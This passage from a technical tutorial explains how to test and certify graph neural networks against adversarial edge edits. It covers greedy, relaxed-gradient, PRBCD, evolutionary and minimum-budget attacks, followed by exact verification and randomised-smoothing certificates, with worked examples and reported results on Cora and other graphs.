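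5. **Shrink or condition the set if the share is too high.** Shrinking means lowering the radius or budget for every input. Conditioning keeps the limit but excludes altered inputs that fail a further requirement, such as a minimum share of original neighbours.
6. **Repeat the check on the new set with fresh inputs**, because the attacker may find other ways to change the label within the tighter limit.

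*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that six people sorted images with geometric masks over them into ten classes, with no time limit, and averaged above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level. This suggests that the masks usually left the true label unchanged, but with only 25 images per level, the check could easily have missed a label-change rate of a few percent.

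For a graph, the tester can fit a block model to the labelled data. They can estimate the two link probabilities from the shares of same-class and different-class node pairs that are linked, and estimate K roughly from the accuracy of a model that uses only the features. They can then generate graphs to produce a table like the one above. At K = 1, a tester who accepts label changes on a tenth of nodes could allow one edit per node but not two. Real graphs with many classes will fit the model less well, so it helps to have a specialist review some of the altered nodes too.

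The acceptable number of label changes depends on the purpose of the test. If 7% of inputs can lose their label, a perfect model might score only 93%. This matters little when comparing models that score 44% and 74%, but a lot when comparing models that score 91% and 94%. Deleting the affected images, as Bartoldson and colleagues do, is less reliable for a new model, since an attack on that model may cause different images to lose their label. Checking the altered images that each model gets wrong takes more work but avoids this problem.

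A lower limit is more likely to exclude changes that preserve the true label, so the tester should also try changes just outside the final set. If raters still give the changed inputs their original label and the model does not, the set is leaving out real failures. The tester can then add that kind of change separately, for example as a limited rotation, without enlarging the norm ball in every direction.

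## Searching an edge budget for the most damaging graph

After choosing an edge budget that mostly preserves the true labels, the tester needs to find the permitted graph that damages the model most. Checking every permitted graph is possible only when the budget or the graph is very small. All other methods search for the worst graph but can miss it.

### The size of the problem

Number the pairs of nodes that the attacker may edit from 1 to n. Let sᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips pair i and 0 if not. Flipping a pair adds the edge if it is missing and deletes it if it exists. With a budget of Δ edits, the attacker's problem is

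maximise L(s), subject to s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≤ Δ, with every sᵢ equal to 0 or 1

where L is the model's loss on the edited graph, added up over the nodes under attack. For a graph classifier, L is the loss on the class of the whole graph. The model's weights stay fixed.

Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes. At 1,000 graphs a second, a tester could check all the one-edit graphs in about an hour, but checking the roughly 6.7 trillion graphs with exactly two edits would take more than 200 years. The number of graphs with 263 edits, the 5% budget, has more than 1,200 digits.

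A graph with only 30 nodes has 435 node pairs, so it has 94,395 two-edit versions and about 13.6 million three-edit versions. A tester can check all of these and find the most damaging one.

### Greedy search

Greedy search tries every permitted single edit, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and repeats this on the edited graph until the budget runs out. If the attacker may change only the edges of one node in Cora, four rounds take about 10,800 trials, while checking every set of four edits would take about 2.2 trillion. Greedy search needs to store little more than the current graph.

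Its weakness is that the best first edits may not belong to the best set of edits. Suppose a model classifies a node by the margin

(same − other) / (same + other)

where "same" is the number of neighbours in the node's own class and "other" is the number in different classes. The node has three neighbours, all in its own class, so its margin is 1. The attacker has four edits and wants the margin as low as possible.

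| Edit | Margin after deleting a same-class neighbour | Margin after adding an other-class neighbour | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Add |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Add |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Either |
| 4 | −0.33 | −0.20 | Delete |

The last row assumes that the third edit was a deletion. If it were an addition, the fourth edit could lower the margin only to −0.20. Greedy search therefore reaches −0.33 at best, whereas deleting all three original neighbours and adding one from another class gives −1. The search goes wrong at the second edit, where it adds another neighbour because this lowers the margin more than a deletion would. Too few edits then remain to delete all the original neighbours.

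Both attacks would succeed if any negative margin changed the prediction. But a model that also uses the node's features might keep its prediction until the margin fell below −0.5. Greedy search would then need a fifth edit, and the tester would wrongly record that the node withstands four edits. Under the half-degree local limit, the attacker could make only one edit at this node, so trying each possible edit would give the exact answer.

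A faster version of greedy search replaces the trials with a gradient, which estimates the effect of every flip from one forward and backward pass through the model. The usual implementation stores a number for every pair of nodes. Nettack is also greedy but scores edits on a simplified linear model.

### Relaxed gradient search

Gradient methods can revise an early choice if edits can be partial. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lets each sᵢ take any value from 0 to 1 and treats it as the probability of flipping pair i. If sᵢ is 0.3, a missing edge gets a weight of 0.3 and an existing edge's weight drops to 0.7. A graph convolutional network can process these fractional edges because each layer uses a weighted sum.

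The search has five steps:

1. Choose starting values for the flip probabilities.
2. Compute how the loss responds to each probability, and move all of them in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the probabilities onto the budget, so that each lies between 0 and 1 and their total is at most Δ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Draw several random graphs, flipping each pair with its final probability. Reject any graph that exceeds the budget, and keep the most damaging of the rest.

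The projection first clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. If the total still exceeds the budget, it subtracts the same amount μ from each unclipped value and then clips the results. For example, the values (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3) add up to 2.5. With a budget of 2, μ is 0.125 and the result is (0.775, 0.675, 0.375, 0.175). With a budget of 1, μ is 0.4 and the result is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0), where the last value has been clipped from −0.1 to 0.

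The attack finds μ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In the example with a budget of 2, the interval starts as −0.7 to 0.9. Its midpoint of 0.1 leaves a total of 2.1, which is over the budget, so μ must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The next midpoint, 0.5, leaves only 0.7, so μ must be below 0.5. The sixth midpoint is 0.125.

The projection limits only the expected number of edits. Drawing from (0.775, 0.675, 0.375, 0.175) gives two edits on average, but about 28% of draws have three or four. The attack has to reject these draws, or it would search a larger set than the tester defined. Xu and colleagues made 20 draws after 200 gradient steps.

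Rounding the values to 0 or 1 after every step would be simpler, but it can stop the search from making progress. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a missing edge that a gradient step raises from 0 to 0.2. Rounding returns it to 0, so the next step starts from the same place. Without rounding, three such steps would raise it to 0.6, which rounds to 1. The paper's attack instead stores an unrestricted number for each possible edge, converts it to a value between 0 and 1 with a smooth function, and keeps only the largest values at the end.

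Xu and colleagues compared relaxed search with two simpler attacks on a graph convolutional network, using a budget of 5% of the edges. One, DICE, randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between different classes. The table shows the share of test nodes misclassified.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
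| Relaxed, cross-entropy loss | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Relaxed, margin loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

Relaxed search caused more errors than greedy search on both graphs, but only by about one to three points. DICE nearly failed, which is a good reason not to test with random edits alone, even when they follow a sensible rule.

The result also depends on what the search tries to maximise. In *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used relaxed search to find the edits that most change a network's output representations, without using labels. On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, changing 5% of the edges lowered a graph classifier's accuracy from 70.0% to 42.9%. On Cora, however, 1,000 edits, almost four times the 5% budget, lowered a node classifier's accuracy only from 80.1% to 77.9%, hardly more than random edits did. A tester who wants to measure accuracy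 should therefore use a loss that tracks classification errors.

### Large graphs and PRBCD

Relaxed search stores a value and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, compare the size of a full adjacency matrix with that of a list containing only the existing edges:

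| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | Existing edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.17 MB |
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.56 GB | 1.8 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers 100M | 111 million | 49,340 TB | 32 GB |

An attack needs more memory than the matrix itself, about 20 GB for PubMed. Geisler and colleagues avoid the full matrix with projected randomised block coordinate descent, or PRBCD, which works on a small random block of node pairs at a time:

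1. Draw a block of b pairs at random, and set their flip probabilities to 0.
2. Compute gradients for those pairs only, and update their probabilities.
3. Project the probabilities onto the budget as before.
4. Keep the pairs with non-zero probabilities and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half are non-zero, replace the half with the lowest probabilities.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and refine the probabilities of those that remain.
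6. Draw a final graph that obeys the budget.

Beyond what the model and graph require, memory use grows with the block size b, which should be larger than the edit budget. On ogbn-arxiv, a block of 3 million node pairs is about 0.02% of the total, and 500 non-overlapping blocks would cover only about a tenth. The search can still work because the attacker does not need one particular edge if many others do similar damage. Geisler and colleagues found that block size mattered little on small graphs but more on larger ones, where extra rounds could make up for a smaller block.

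On Cora-ML, with 10% of edges changed, PRBCD lowered a graph convolutional network's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for full relaxed search. A greedy version that also works on random blocks lowered it further, to 62.2%. Greedy search can therefore beat relaxed search in practice, despite the four-edit example.

Training a model on ogbn-arxiv and attacking it with PRBCD for 500 rounds together took less than two minutes. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges lowered accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a model that ignores edges. For attacks on single nodes, the researchers adapted PRBCD to PPRGo, a model designed for very large graphs, and ran it on all 111 million nodes of Papers 100M with less than 11 GB of graphics memory.

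### Adding local limits

The PRBCD projection enforces only the global budget. Adding a limit at every node makes an exact projection much harder, because each edit counts toward the limits of two nodes. Gosch and colleagues therefore use a greedy projection in their version, LRBCD. This projection sorts the candidate edits from highest to lowest value and accepts each one that does not exceed the remaining global budget or the remaining limit at either node.

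Suppose the global budget is two edits, each node allows one, and the search has given four candidates these values:

| Candidate edit | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.9 | Accept |
| A–C | 0.8 | Reject, because A has no allowance left |
| B–D | 0.5 | Reject, because B has no allowance left |
| C–D | 0.3 | Accept |

The accepted edits have a total value of 1.2. Choosing A–C and B–D would have given 1.3, so the greedy projection can miss the best combination. (During the search it also accepts parts of edits, and only the final selection uses whole ones.)

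The sorting takes little time. Memory still grows with the block size, but the block should now have at least as many pairs as the graph has nodes. This approximation is a reasonable tradeoff for enforcing the local limits.

### Choosing the loss

Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient attacks therefore need a smoother substitute, usually the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy works well for attacking one node, but it can waste a budget shared among many nodes.

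Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.05 for one node, which it already misclassifies, and 0.55 for another. Lowering the first probability to 0.01 raises the cross-entropy by 1.61 without causing a new error, while lowering the second to 0.45 causes an error but raises the cross-entropy by only 0.20. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the first change if both required the same number of edits.

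Geisler and colleagues often saw this on large graphs, where the loss kept rising although accuracy did not fall. They compared several losses, which differ in how strongly they push on each node:

| Loss | Already misclassified | Narrowly correct | Confidently correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Strong push | Moderate push | Weak push |
| Carlini–Wagner margin | None | Full push | Full push |
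| Masked cross-entropy | None | Moderate push | Weak push |
| Tanh margin | Weak once well past the boundary | Strong push | Weak push |

The Carlini–Wagner margin excludes nodes the model already misclassifies, but it gives equal weight to all the others. An attack that maximises it can use the whole budget on confident predictions without changing any. Masked cross-entropy averages only over correctly classified nodes, so it also excludes existing errors, but it gives more weight to the predictions closest to changing.

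The tanh margin is tanh(z_other − z_correct), where z_correct is the model's score for the correct class before it converts scores to probabilities, and z_other is the highest score for any other class. Its slope is 1 when the two scores are equal and about 0.01 when they differ by 3, in either direction.

The best loss function also depends on the search method. Masked cross-entropy was much better than ordinary cross-entropy for greedy attacks, and in one test on PubMed it doubled the drop in accuracy, but it hardly helped relaxed search. One likely reason is that masked cross-entropy stops counting a node once the model misclassifies it, so the projection reduces the edits that caused the error and the prediction becomes correct again. The tanh margin avoids this by continuing to push the node a little past the decision boundary. Geisler and colleagues use masked cross-entropy for greedy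 attacks and the tanh margin for the others.

### Evolutionary search

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, use neither gradients nor partial edges, because a gradient can poorly predict the effect of adding or removing a whole edge. On Cora-ML, they found edge flips that raised the loss when the gradient predicted a fall. They also found pairs of flips that each lowered the loss alone but raised it together.

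EvA works on a population of candidate attacks. Each candidate is a list of Δ numbers, where each number identifies a pair of nodes to flip. If a list contains the same pair twice, it simply makes fewer edits, so no candidate can exceed the global budget. The search then repeats four steps:

1. **Score** each candidate by applying its edits and measuring the model's accuracy. Lower accuracy is better.
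2. **Select** parents by drawing small random groups and taking the best candidates from them. The best candidates also go straight into the next population.
3. **Cross over** two parents by joining part of one list to part of the other. With one cut in the middle, (12, 480, 77, 903) and (5, 31, 640, 88) give (12, 480, 640, 88).
4. **Mutate** the new lists by replacing some pairs at random. Each replacement must touch a target node that the model still classifies correctly.

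The lists take up memory equal to the population size multiplied by the budget. With 1,000 candidates and 263 edits on Cora, they hold 263,000 numbers, compared with almost 3.7 million node pairs in the graph. The search can also score several candidates at once by combining their graphs into one large graph with disconnected parts, which saves time but uses more memory.

Scoring by accuracy accounts for most of EvA's advantage over earlier evolutionary attacks. On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, a plain version that scored by cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 76.9%. Targeted mutation alone reduced it to 68.8%, scoring by accuracy alone to 48.3%, and the two together to 42.0%.

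EvA also beat PRBCD at every budget in the main Cora-ML test of a graph convolutional network. Each budget is a fraction of the edges that touch the attacked nodes.

| Budget | Accuracy under PRBCD | Accuracy under EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more on average than the best earlier attack. On Cora-ML, with local limits and a 10% budget, EvA cut accuracy to 56.1%, while LRBCD cut it to 64.4%. Robust accuracies measured only with PRBCD or LRBCD may therefore be well above the true worst case, especially at budgets of 5% or more.

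In attacks on single nodes, PRBCD did better with a budget of one edit and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten edits per node on Cora-ML, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. EvA uses the tanh margin for these attacks because the accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1, which doesn't show whether a candidate is getting closer to changing the prediction. PRBCD's advantage at one edit has little practical value on a graph of this size, since a tester can try every edge at the target node.

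Large graphs are harder for EvA because random candidates cover little of the search space. On ogbn-arxiv with a 1% budget, accuracy was 66.9% under EvA and 66.3% under PRBCD. Splitting the target nodes into groups and attacking one group after another, each with its share of the budget, lowered accuracy under EvA to 61.1%. The same split made PRBCD considerably more effective too, but EvA with the split still lowered accuracy more.

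EvA is also suited to an attacker who controls only some accounts. In another ogbn-arxiv test, the attacker controlled 1,000 random nodes and targeted 1,500 others. With a 1% budget, accuracy was 59.3% under EvA and 64.9% under PRBCD. With a 5% budget, the gap was less than one point.

EvA's main drawback is that it is slow, because it runs the model on every candidate in every round. Its attack kept improving with a larger population and more rounds, whereas PRBCD gained little from larger blocks or more steps. EvA is therefore a good choice when there is computing time to spare, but a poor one against a service that limits the number of queries.

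### Finding the smallest successful budget

A fixed budget shows which nodes fail within it but not how many edits each one needs. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, developed MiBTack to find that number. It plays the same role for graphs as a minimum-norm attack does for images, and attacks one node at a time:

1. Take one trial step towards each wrong class, and start in the direction that helps the attack most.
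2. Update the edge values by gradient, as in relaxed search.
3. Keep only as many non-zero values as the current budget allows. For (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3) and a budget of 2, subtract the third-largest value from each and set negative results to 0, which leaves (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0).
4. Turn every non-zero value into a whole edit and test the model on the resulting graph.
5. If the model misclassifies the node, reduce the budget by at least 1. If it does not, increase the budget by at least 1.
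6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with gradually smaller steps, and record the smallest successful attack.

Step 4 rounds the values only for the test. The next iteration continues from the fractional values, so the search keeps its progress. MiBTack changes only edges at the target node, so it needs one value for each possible neighbour, or about 2,700 on Cora.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 nodes in each of four graphs and made the model misclassify every one. The table compares MiBTack with a version that replaces its gradient search with greedy search, both attacking a graph convolutional network:

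| Graph | Total edits, greedy | Total edits, MiBTack | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 385 | 330 | 14% |
| Citeseer | 484 | 444 | 8% |
| Polblogs | 2,038 | 1,961 | 4% |
| PubMed | 357 | 348 | 3% |

MiBTack needed the fewest edits in most comparisons with other attacks. Its advantage over greedy search was modest. On Cora, MiBTack needed an average of 1.3 edits per node and greedy search needed 1.5, so greedy search often gives a good enough first estimate. Both numbers are upper bounds on the true minimum.

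The results for individual nodes also help in choosing a local limit. Nodes with more neighbours generally withstood more edits, but on Cora and Citeseer many failed after fewer edits than half their degree, so limiting edits at the target to half its degree would not have stopped those attacks.

### Graph transformers

A graph transformer lets nodes exchange information through learned attention, even if no edge joins them. Many of these models receive the graph's structure as extra inputs, such as the shortest-path distance between two nodes. Relaxed search cannot use such an input directly, because the distance counts whole edges and an edge with a value of 0.3 has no defined effect on it.

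The tester has to replace the input with a version that accepts partial edges and agrees with the original when every edge is 0 or 1. For shortest paths, the tester can give an edge with value s a length of 1/s. A full edge then has length 1, an edge with value 0.4 has length 2.5, and a missing edge is infinitely long. If the model has learned separate settings for distances 2 and 3, the attack can use their average for 2.5.

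Foth and colleagues designed gradient attacks of this kind for five graph transformers, covering inputs based on shortest paths, random walks, and the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. A poor replacement can give misleading gradients and make a model look more robust than it is. The evolutionary attack EvA is therefore worth running as well, because it uses the original model and needs only its predictions.

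### Which method to use

The choice of search method depends mainly on the size of the graph, the budget, and whether the tester can compute gradients. The sizes below are rough guides for a single graphics card.

| Situation | Method | Main memory cost beyond the model and graph |
|---|---|---|
| One edit, or two or three on a very small graph | Try every permitted graph | Almost none |
| A few edits at one node | Greedy trials, then EvA with the tanh margin | Almost none for greedy trials |
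| Up to about 10,000 nodes, with gradients | Relaxed search with the tanh margin | One value per node pair |
| More nodes, with gradients | PRBCD, or LRBCD with local limits | One value per pair in the block |
| Predictions only, or plenty of computing time | EvA, with the targets split into groups on large graphs | Population size × budget |
| Smallest number of edits for each node | MiBTack | One value per possible neighbour |

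For a small graph classifier that limits the number of queries, the Bayesian attack by Wan and colleagues is a better choice than EvA because it uses earlier results to decide which edits to try next.

Whatever the search method, the tester should attack the actual model, including any defence. Zhang and colleagues took attacks designed for an ordinary network and used them on one that first removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. On Cora, accuracy under attack rose from 0 to about 70%. When they limited MiBTack to edges the filter would keep, accuracy fell sharply again with only a few more edits. Geisler and colleagues found a similar problem on ogbn-arxiv, where an attack built on a simplified model succeeded against 58% of target nodes. PRBCD attacked the real network with the same budget and succeeded against 92%.

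The test nodes should also be absent from the training graph. Gosch and colleagues point out that a model could otherwise memorise the clean graph and use it in place of any edited one, which would make it perfectly robust without learning anything useful. One flexible network in their experiments came close to this after adversarial training on Cora, keeping almost the same accuracy under severe attacks on its training graph.

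It helps to run two different kinds of search, since each can miss damaging graphs that the other finds. If every node has its own budget and the tester attacks each node separately, a node counts as a failure if either search makes the model misclassify it. If the nodes share one budget, the tester should report the lowest accuracy that either search found on a single graph. Combining the errors from two graphs could overstate the damage, because causing them all at once might take more edits than the budget allows.

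## Proving that no permitted graph changes the prediction

When every attack on a node fails, either the node is robust or the attacks were too weak. A certificate shows that the node is robust by proving that no permitted graph changes the prediction. Suppose a model keeps 70% accuracy under the best attack tried, and a tester can certify 40% of nodes as both correct and robust. The model's accuracy under the worst permitted changes is then between 40% and 70%, and only a better attack or a better proof can narrow that range.

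Most certificates for graphs treat one node at a time and let the attacker use the whole edit budget on it. If the nodes share one budget, the fraction of nodes certified this way is still a valid lower bound on the fraction that are robust, but it may be well below it, because the attacker may not have enough edits to make the worst changes for every node at once.

The difficulty of the proof depends on the shape of the admissible set, not just its size. If the only limit is on the number of edits at each node, some models allow an exact answer in seconds. Adding a limit on the total number of edits leaves fewer graphs to rule out, but it can make the exact answer infeasible to compute.

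### Local budgets and random walks

Bojchevski and Günnemann showed this for a family of models that use PageRank, a measure best known for ranking web pages. In their main model, a neural network scores every class for each node from that node's features alone. The model then averages these scores across nodes, weighting each node by how often a random walk visits it. The walk starts at the node being classified. At each step, it follows a random outgoing edge with probability 0.85 and otherwise returns to the start.

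Editing edges changes where the walker goes but not the scores. To change a prediction from class A to class B, the attacker has to steer the walker towards nodes that score higher for B than for A. Each node's reward is its B score minus its A score. The attack succeeds if some permitted set of edges makes the walker's average reward positive.

With only local budgets, a method called policy iteration finds the best set of edges:

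1. Start with any permitted graph.
2. Compute each node's value, which is the total reward a walker collects on average from there before its next jump.
3. At each node, rank the possible edits by how much they help, and choose the best ones up to that node's limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen edits stop changing.

Adding an edge helps if the new neighbour's value is above the average of the current neighbours, and deleting one helps if its value is below that average. Take a node whose neighbours have values of 2, 4 and 9. The attacker may make two edits and could add a neighbour with a value of 12. For simplicity, hold those values fixed:

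| Round | Current average | Gain from adding 12 | Gain from deleting 2 | Gain from deleting 4 | Edits chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | Add 12, delete 2 |
| 2 | 8.33 | 3.67 | 6.33 | 4.33 | Delete 2, delete 4 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 5.00 | Delete 2, delete 4 |

The second round drops the addition that looked best in the first round, which greedy search could not do. The final average of 9 is the highest that two edits can reach.

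This works because an edit at one node doesn't use any of another node's budget, and raising one node's value never lowers another's. The best edits are also the same whichever node the attacker targets. One run for each ordered pair of classes therefore covers the whole graph, or 42 runs for Cora-ML's seven classes. With 10,000 fragile edges (pairs the attacker may change), the algorithm took only a few rounds and a few seconds. Since the answer is exact, every node without a certificate can be attacked successfully.

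A global budget removes this independence. An edit at one node now leaves one fewer for the others, so the attacker has to compare combinations of edits across the whole graph. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They relax it to a linear program in which an edge can be partly on and partly off. The relaxed problem still includes every real attack, so a node is safe if the relaxed attacker fails. The node remains undecided if the attacker succeeds, because the attack may depend on an edge that is only partly on.

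The exact method covers a much stronger attacker than most tests use. In one setting, each node's local budget was one less than its degree. On a graph with 2,995 nodes and 8,416 edges, those budgets total at least 5,421 edits. Adding a global limit considerably increased the number of certified nodes, but the relaxation can be slow. When Bojchevski and colleagues later tried it with edge additions on Cora-ML, it ran for more than 12 hours.

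### Exact proofs by constraint solving

PageRank certificates do not work for ordinary graph neural networks, whose layers apply a non-linear function after each round of combining neighbours' features. In *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) handle these networks by expressing the question as constraints. Their tool, GNNev, creates a yes-or-no variable for every fragile edge and limits the sums of these variables to the global and local budgets. Further equations reproduce each layer of the network, and a last condition requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. If a solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values describe a successful attack. If it proves that none exist, the node is robust.

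The solver works much faster when it starts with a narrow range for each internal value, and the edit budget helps narrow those ranges. Suppose a node has one permanent neighbour with a value of 0 to 1 and two deletable neighbours with values of 2 to 3 and 3 to 5. The attacker can make only one edit, either deleting one of those two neighbours or adding a new one with a value of −3 to 4 or −2 to 2.

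| How the layer combines neighbours | Range ignoring the budget | Range with one edit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value | −3 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Mean | −1.67 to 3.33 | 0.5 to 3.25 |

Without the budget, the lowest mean comes from deleting both deletable neighbours and adding both new ones. With one edit, the worst choice is to add the neighbour whose value may be as low as −3, which gives (0 + 2 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0.5. GNNev passes these ranges from each layer to the next, so tightening them in one layer also tightens them in later layers. For a three-layer network on Yelp, a graph of online reviews, tightening cut the average width of the final ranges from 35 to 12 when layers took the mean, and from 7,880 to 712 when they took the sum.

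GNNev also starts by giving the solver only the last layer, using the ranges in place of the earlier layers. If no attack exists even then, the proof is complete. Otherwise, it adds the previous layer and tries again. This saves a lot of work on large graphs, because each earlier layer usually brings in many more nodes.

Earlier exact tools handled only networks in which each node adds up its neighbours' values. GNNev also handles the mean and the maximum, although it slowed down for the maximum at budgets of five or more. Liu and colleagues tested three-layer networks with a time limit of 300 seconds per node or graph. The table shows results for networks that use sums, when the attacker could only delete edges. ENZYMES contains 600 protein graphs with about 33 nodes each.

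| Deletions allowed | Cora nodes decided, of 2,708 | Of these, robust | ENZYMES graphs decided, of 600 | Of these, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,708 | 2,544 | 600 | 582 |
| 2 | 2,708 | 2,404 | 495 | 399 |
| 5 | 2,708 | 2,259 | 152 | 43 |
| 10 | 2,708 | 2,251 | 210 | 9 |
| 50 | 2,708 | 2,251 | 544 | 2 |

The solver averaged five to eight seconds per Cora node. On ENZYMES, budgets of five and ten were the hardest. At a budget of 50, an attack nearly always existed and the solver could usually find it, but at five the solver often ran out of time before finding an attack or ruling one out. The "robust" columns use a lenient test, because this comparison followed an older tool in checking only one alternative class for each prediction. In a network with seven classes, an attack could still change the prediction to one of the other five.

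The largest graphs were Yelp, with 45,954 nodes, and a graph of Amazon users, with 11,944. Liu and colleagues checked 1,000 nodes from each, all with at most 200 other nodes within three steps. The size of this neighbourhood matters more than the size of the graph.

The evidence is weakest for edge additions. For node classification, the tests allowed only one randomly chosen absent edge per node to be added, although a Cora node has about 2,700 possible new neighbours. The proofs are exact for that small set but don't cover an attacker who can add any absent edge.

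Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, present a newer, faster tool called RobLight, which replaces the general-purpose solver with a quick check that can return "attack found", "no attack" or "unknown". After an "unknown", RobLight picks one undecided edge and examines two smaller problems, one with the edge present and one with it absent. In the worst case the number of problems doubles with every fragile edge, but the budgets rule out many of these problems. For example, if a node has five deletable edges and a local budget of two, then after two deletions the other three must stay. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight outperforms GNNev, though RobLight does not cover changes to node features.

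### Gaussian noise for continuous features

Unlike exact methods, randomised smoothing uses only the model's answers and requires no knowledge of how the model works inside. The tester adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer as the prediction. A small change to the input can only slightly change the mixture of noisy copies, so if the majority is large enough, the prediction stays the same.

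For continuous features the noise is usually Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ in every feature, and the guarantee covers an l-2 ball. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the radius as

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. The method remains standard for continuous inputs, and *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) uses it to certify a recent type of neural network called a Kolmogorov–Arnold network.

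A radius of 0.64 is useless for a graph, because flipping one edge is a change of l-2 length 1. Covering nine flips takes a radius of 3. At σ = 0.5, that radius would require the winning class to lose no more than about one vote in a billion. More noise relaxes that requirement, but it makes a 0 hard to tell from a 1 and gives almost every pair of nodes a fractional edge.

### Unequal flip rates for sparse graphs

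For 0/1 data, the natural noise is to flip entries at random, but a sparse graph has far more absent edges than real ones. On Cora, flipping each of the 3.67 million pairs of nodes with a probability of 1% deletes only about 53 of the 5,278 real edges but adds about 36,600 false ones. The average node then has 27 false neighbours and four real ones, so a model can learn little from the graph.

Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges. The table applies three such pairs to Cora. The second pair comes from the EvA experiment below, and the third from a test by Bojchevski and colleagues that also perturbed node features.

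| Chance of adding each absent edge | Chance of deleting each real edge | False edges added | Real edges left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 36,600 | 5,225 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 3,660 | 3,167 |
| 0.002% | 40% | 73 | 3,167 |

Even a rate of 0.1% leaves more false edges than real ones.

The proof is easiest to follow when the noise only deletes edges. Suppose it deletes each edge with probability 0.8, and one class wins 95% of the votes on the clean graph. An attacker then adds two edges. The noise removes both of them 64% of the time, and those noisy copies look exactly like noisy copies of the clean graph. The class therefore gets at least 0.64 × 0.95, or about 61%, of the votes on the attacked graph, and still wins. With three added edges, the guaranteed share drops to 49%, which is below half, so the proof no longer guarantees the prediction.

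If the attacker deletes ten edges instead, the noise would have removed all ten from the clean graph 10.7% of the time, and in those cases the clean and attacked versions look alike. The class loses 5% of all votes on the clean graph. Even if every lost vote came from those cases, the class would still win 53% of the votes there. The same majority therefore guarantees the prediction against ten deletions but only two additions.

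The experiments show the same imbalance. On Cora-ML, Bojchevski and colleagues first certified changes to the nodes' features, which record the words in each paper and are also sparse 0/1 data.

| Chance of adding a word | Chance of deleting a word | Average deletions certified | Average additions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 60% | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 80% | 12.7 | 4.9 |

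Unequal rates helped in both directions, and the researchers report that the benefit was even larger for edges. Edge additions were the hardest changes to certify. Most nodes have few neighbours, so a handful of new ones from another class can change the prediction.

Smoothing works for any model and for whole-graph classification too, but has three limitations. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so whoever deploys the model has to run the vote. The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the tester estimates the vote shares from samples. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million samples for 99% confidence, and certifying all the Cora-ML test nodes took under 25 minutes. Finally, smoothing does not use the model's structure, so it may prove less than an exact verifier that does.

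This certificate handles a global budget easily, however, because the proof depends only on how many edges the attacker adds and deletes. Local limits would shrink the set of permitted graphs but would not strengthen the certificate.

### Recent results for inserted edges

Noise strong enough to cover many added edges can make the model very inaccurate. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smoothed model for Citeseer that had to withstand up to 20 inserted edges. Its clean accuracy and certified accuracy were both 14.7%, slightly below random guessing among six classes.

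Lai and colleagues made two repairs. Before the model classifies each noisy graph, a separate step removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features and adds edges between similar ones. The vote then excludes low-confidence predictions. Together, these changes raised certified accuracy to 72.6% at the same budget of 20 insertions, with less than 1% more running time. They prove that the guarantee still holds with both changes.

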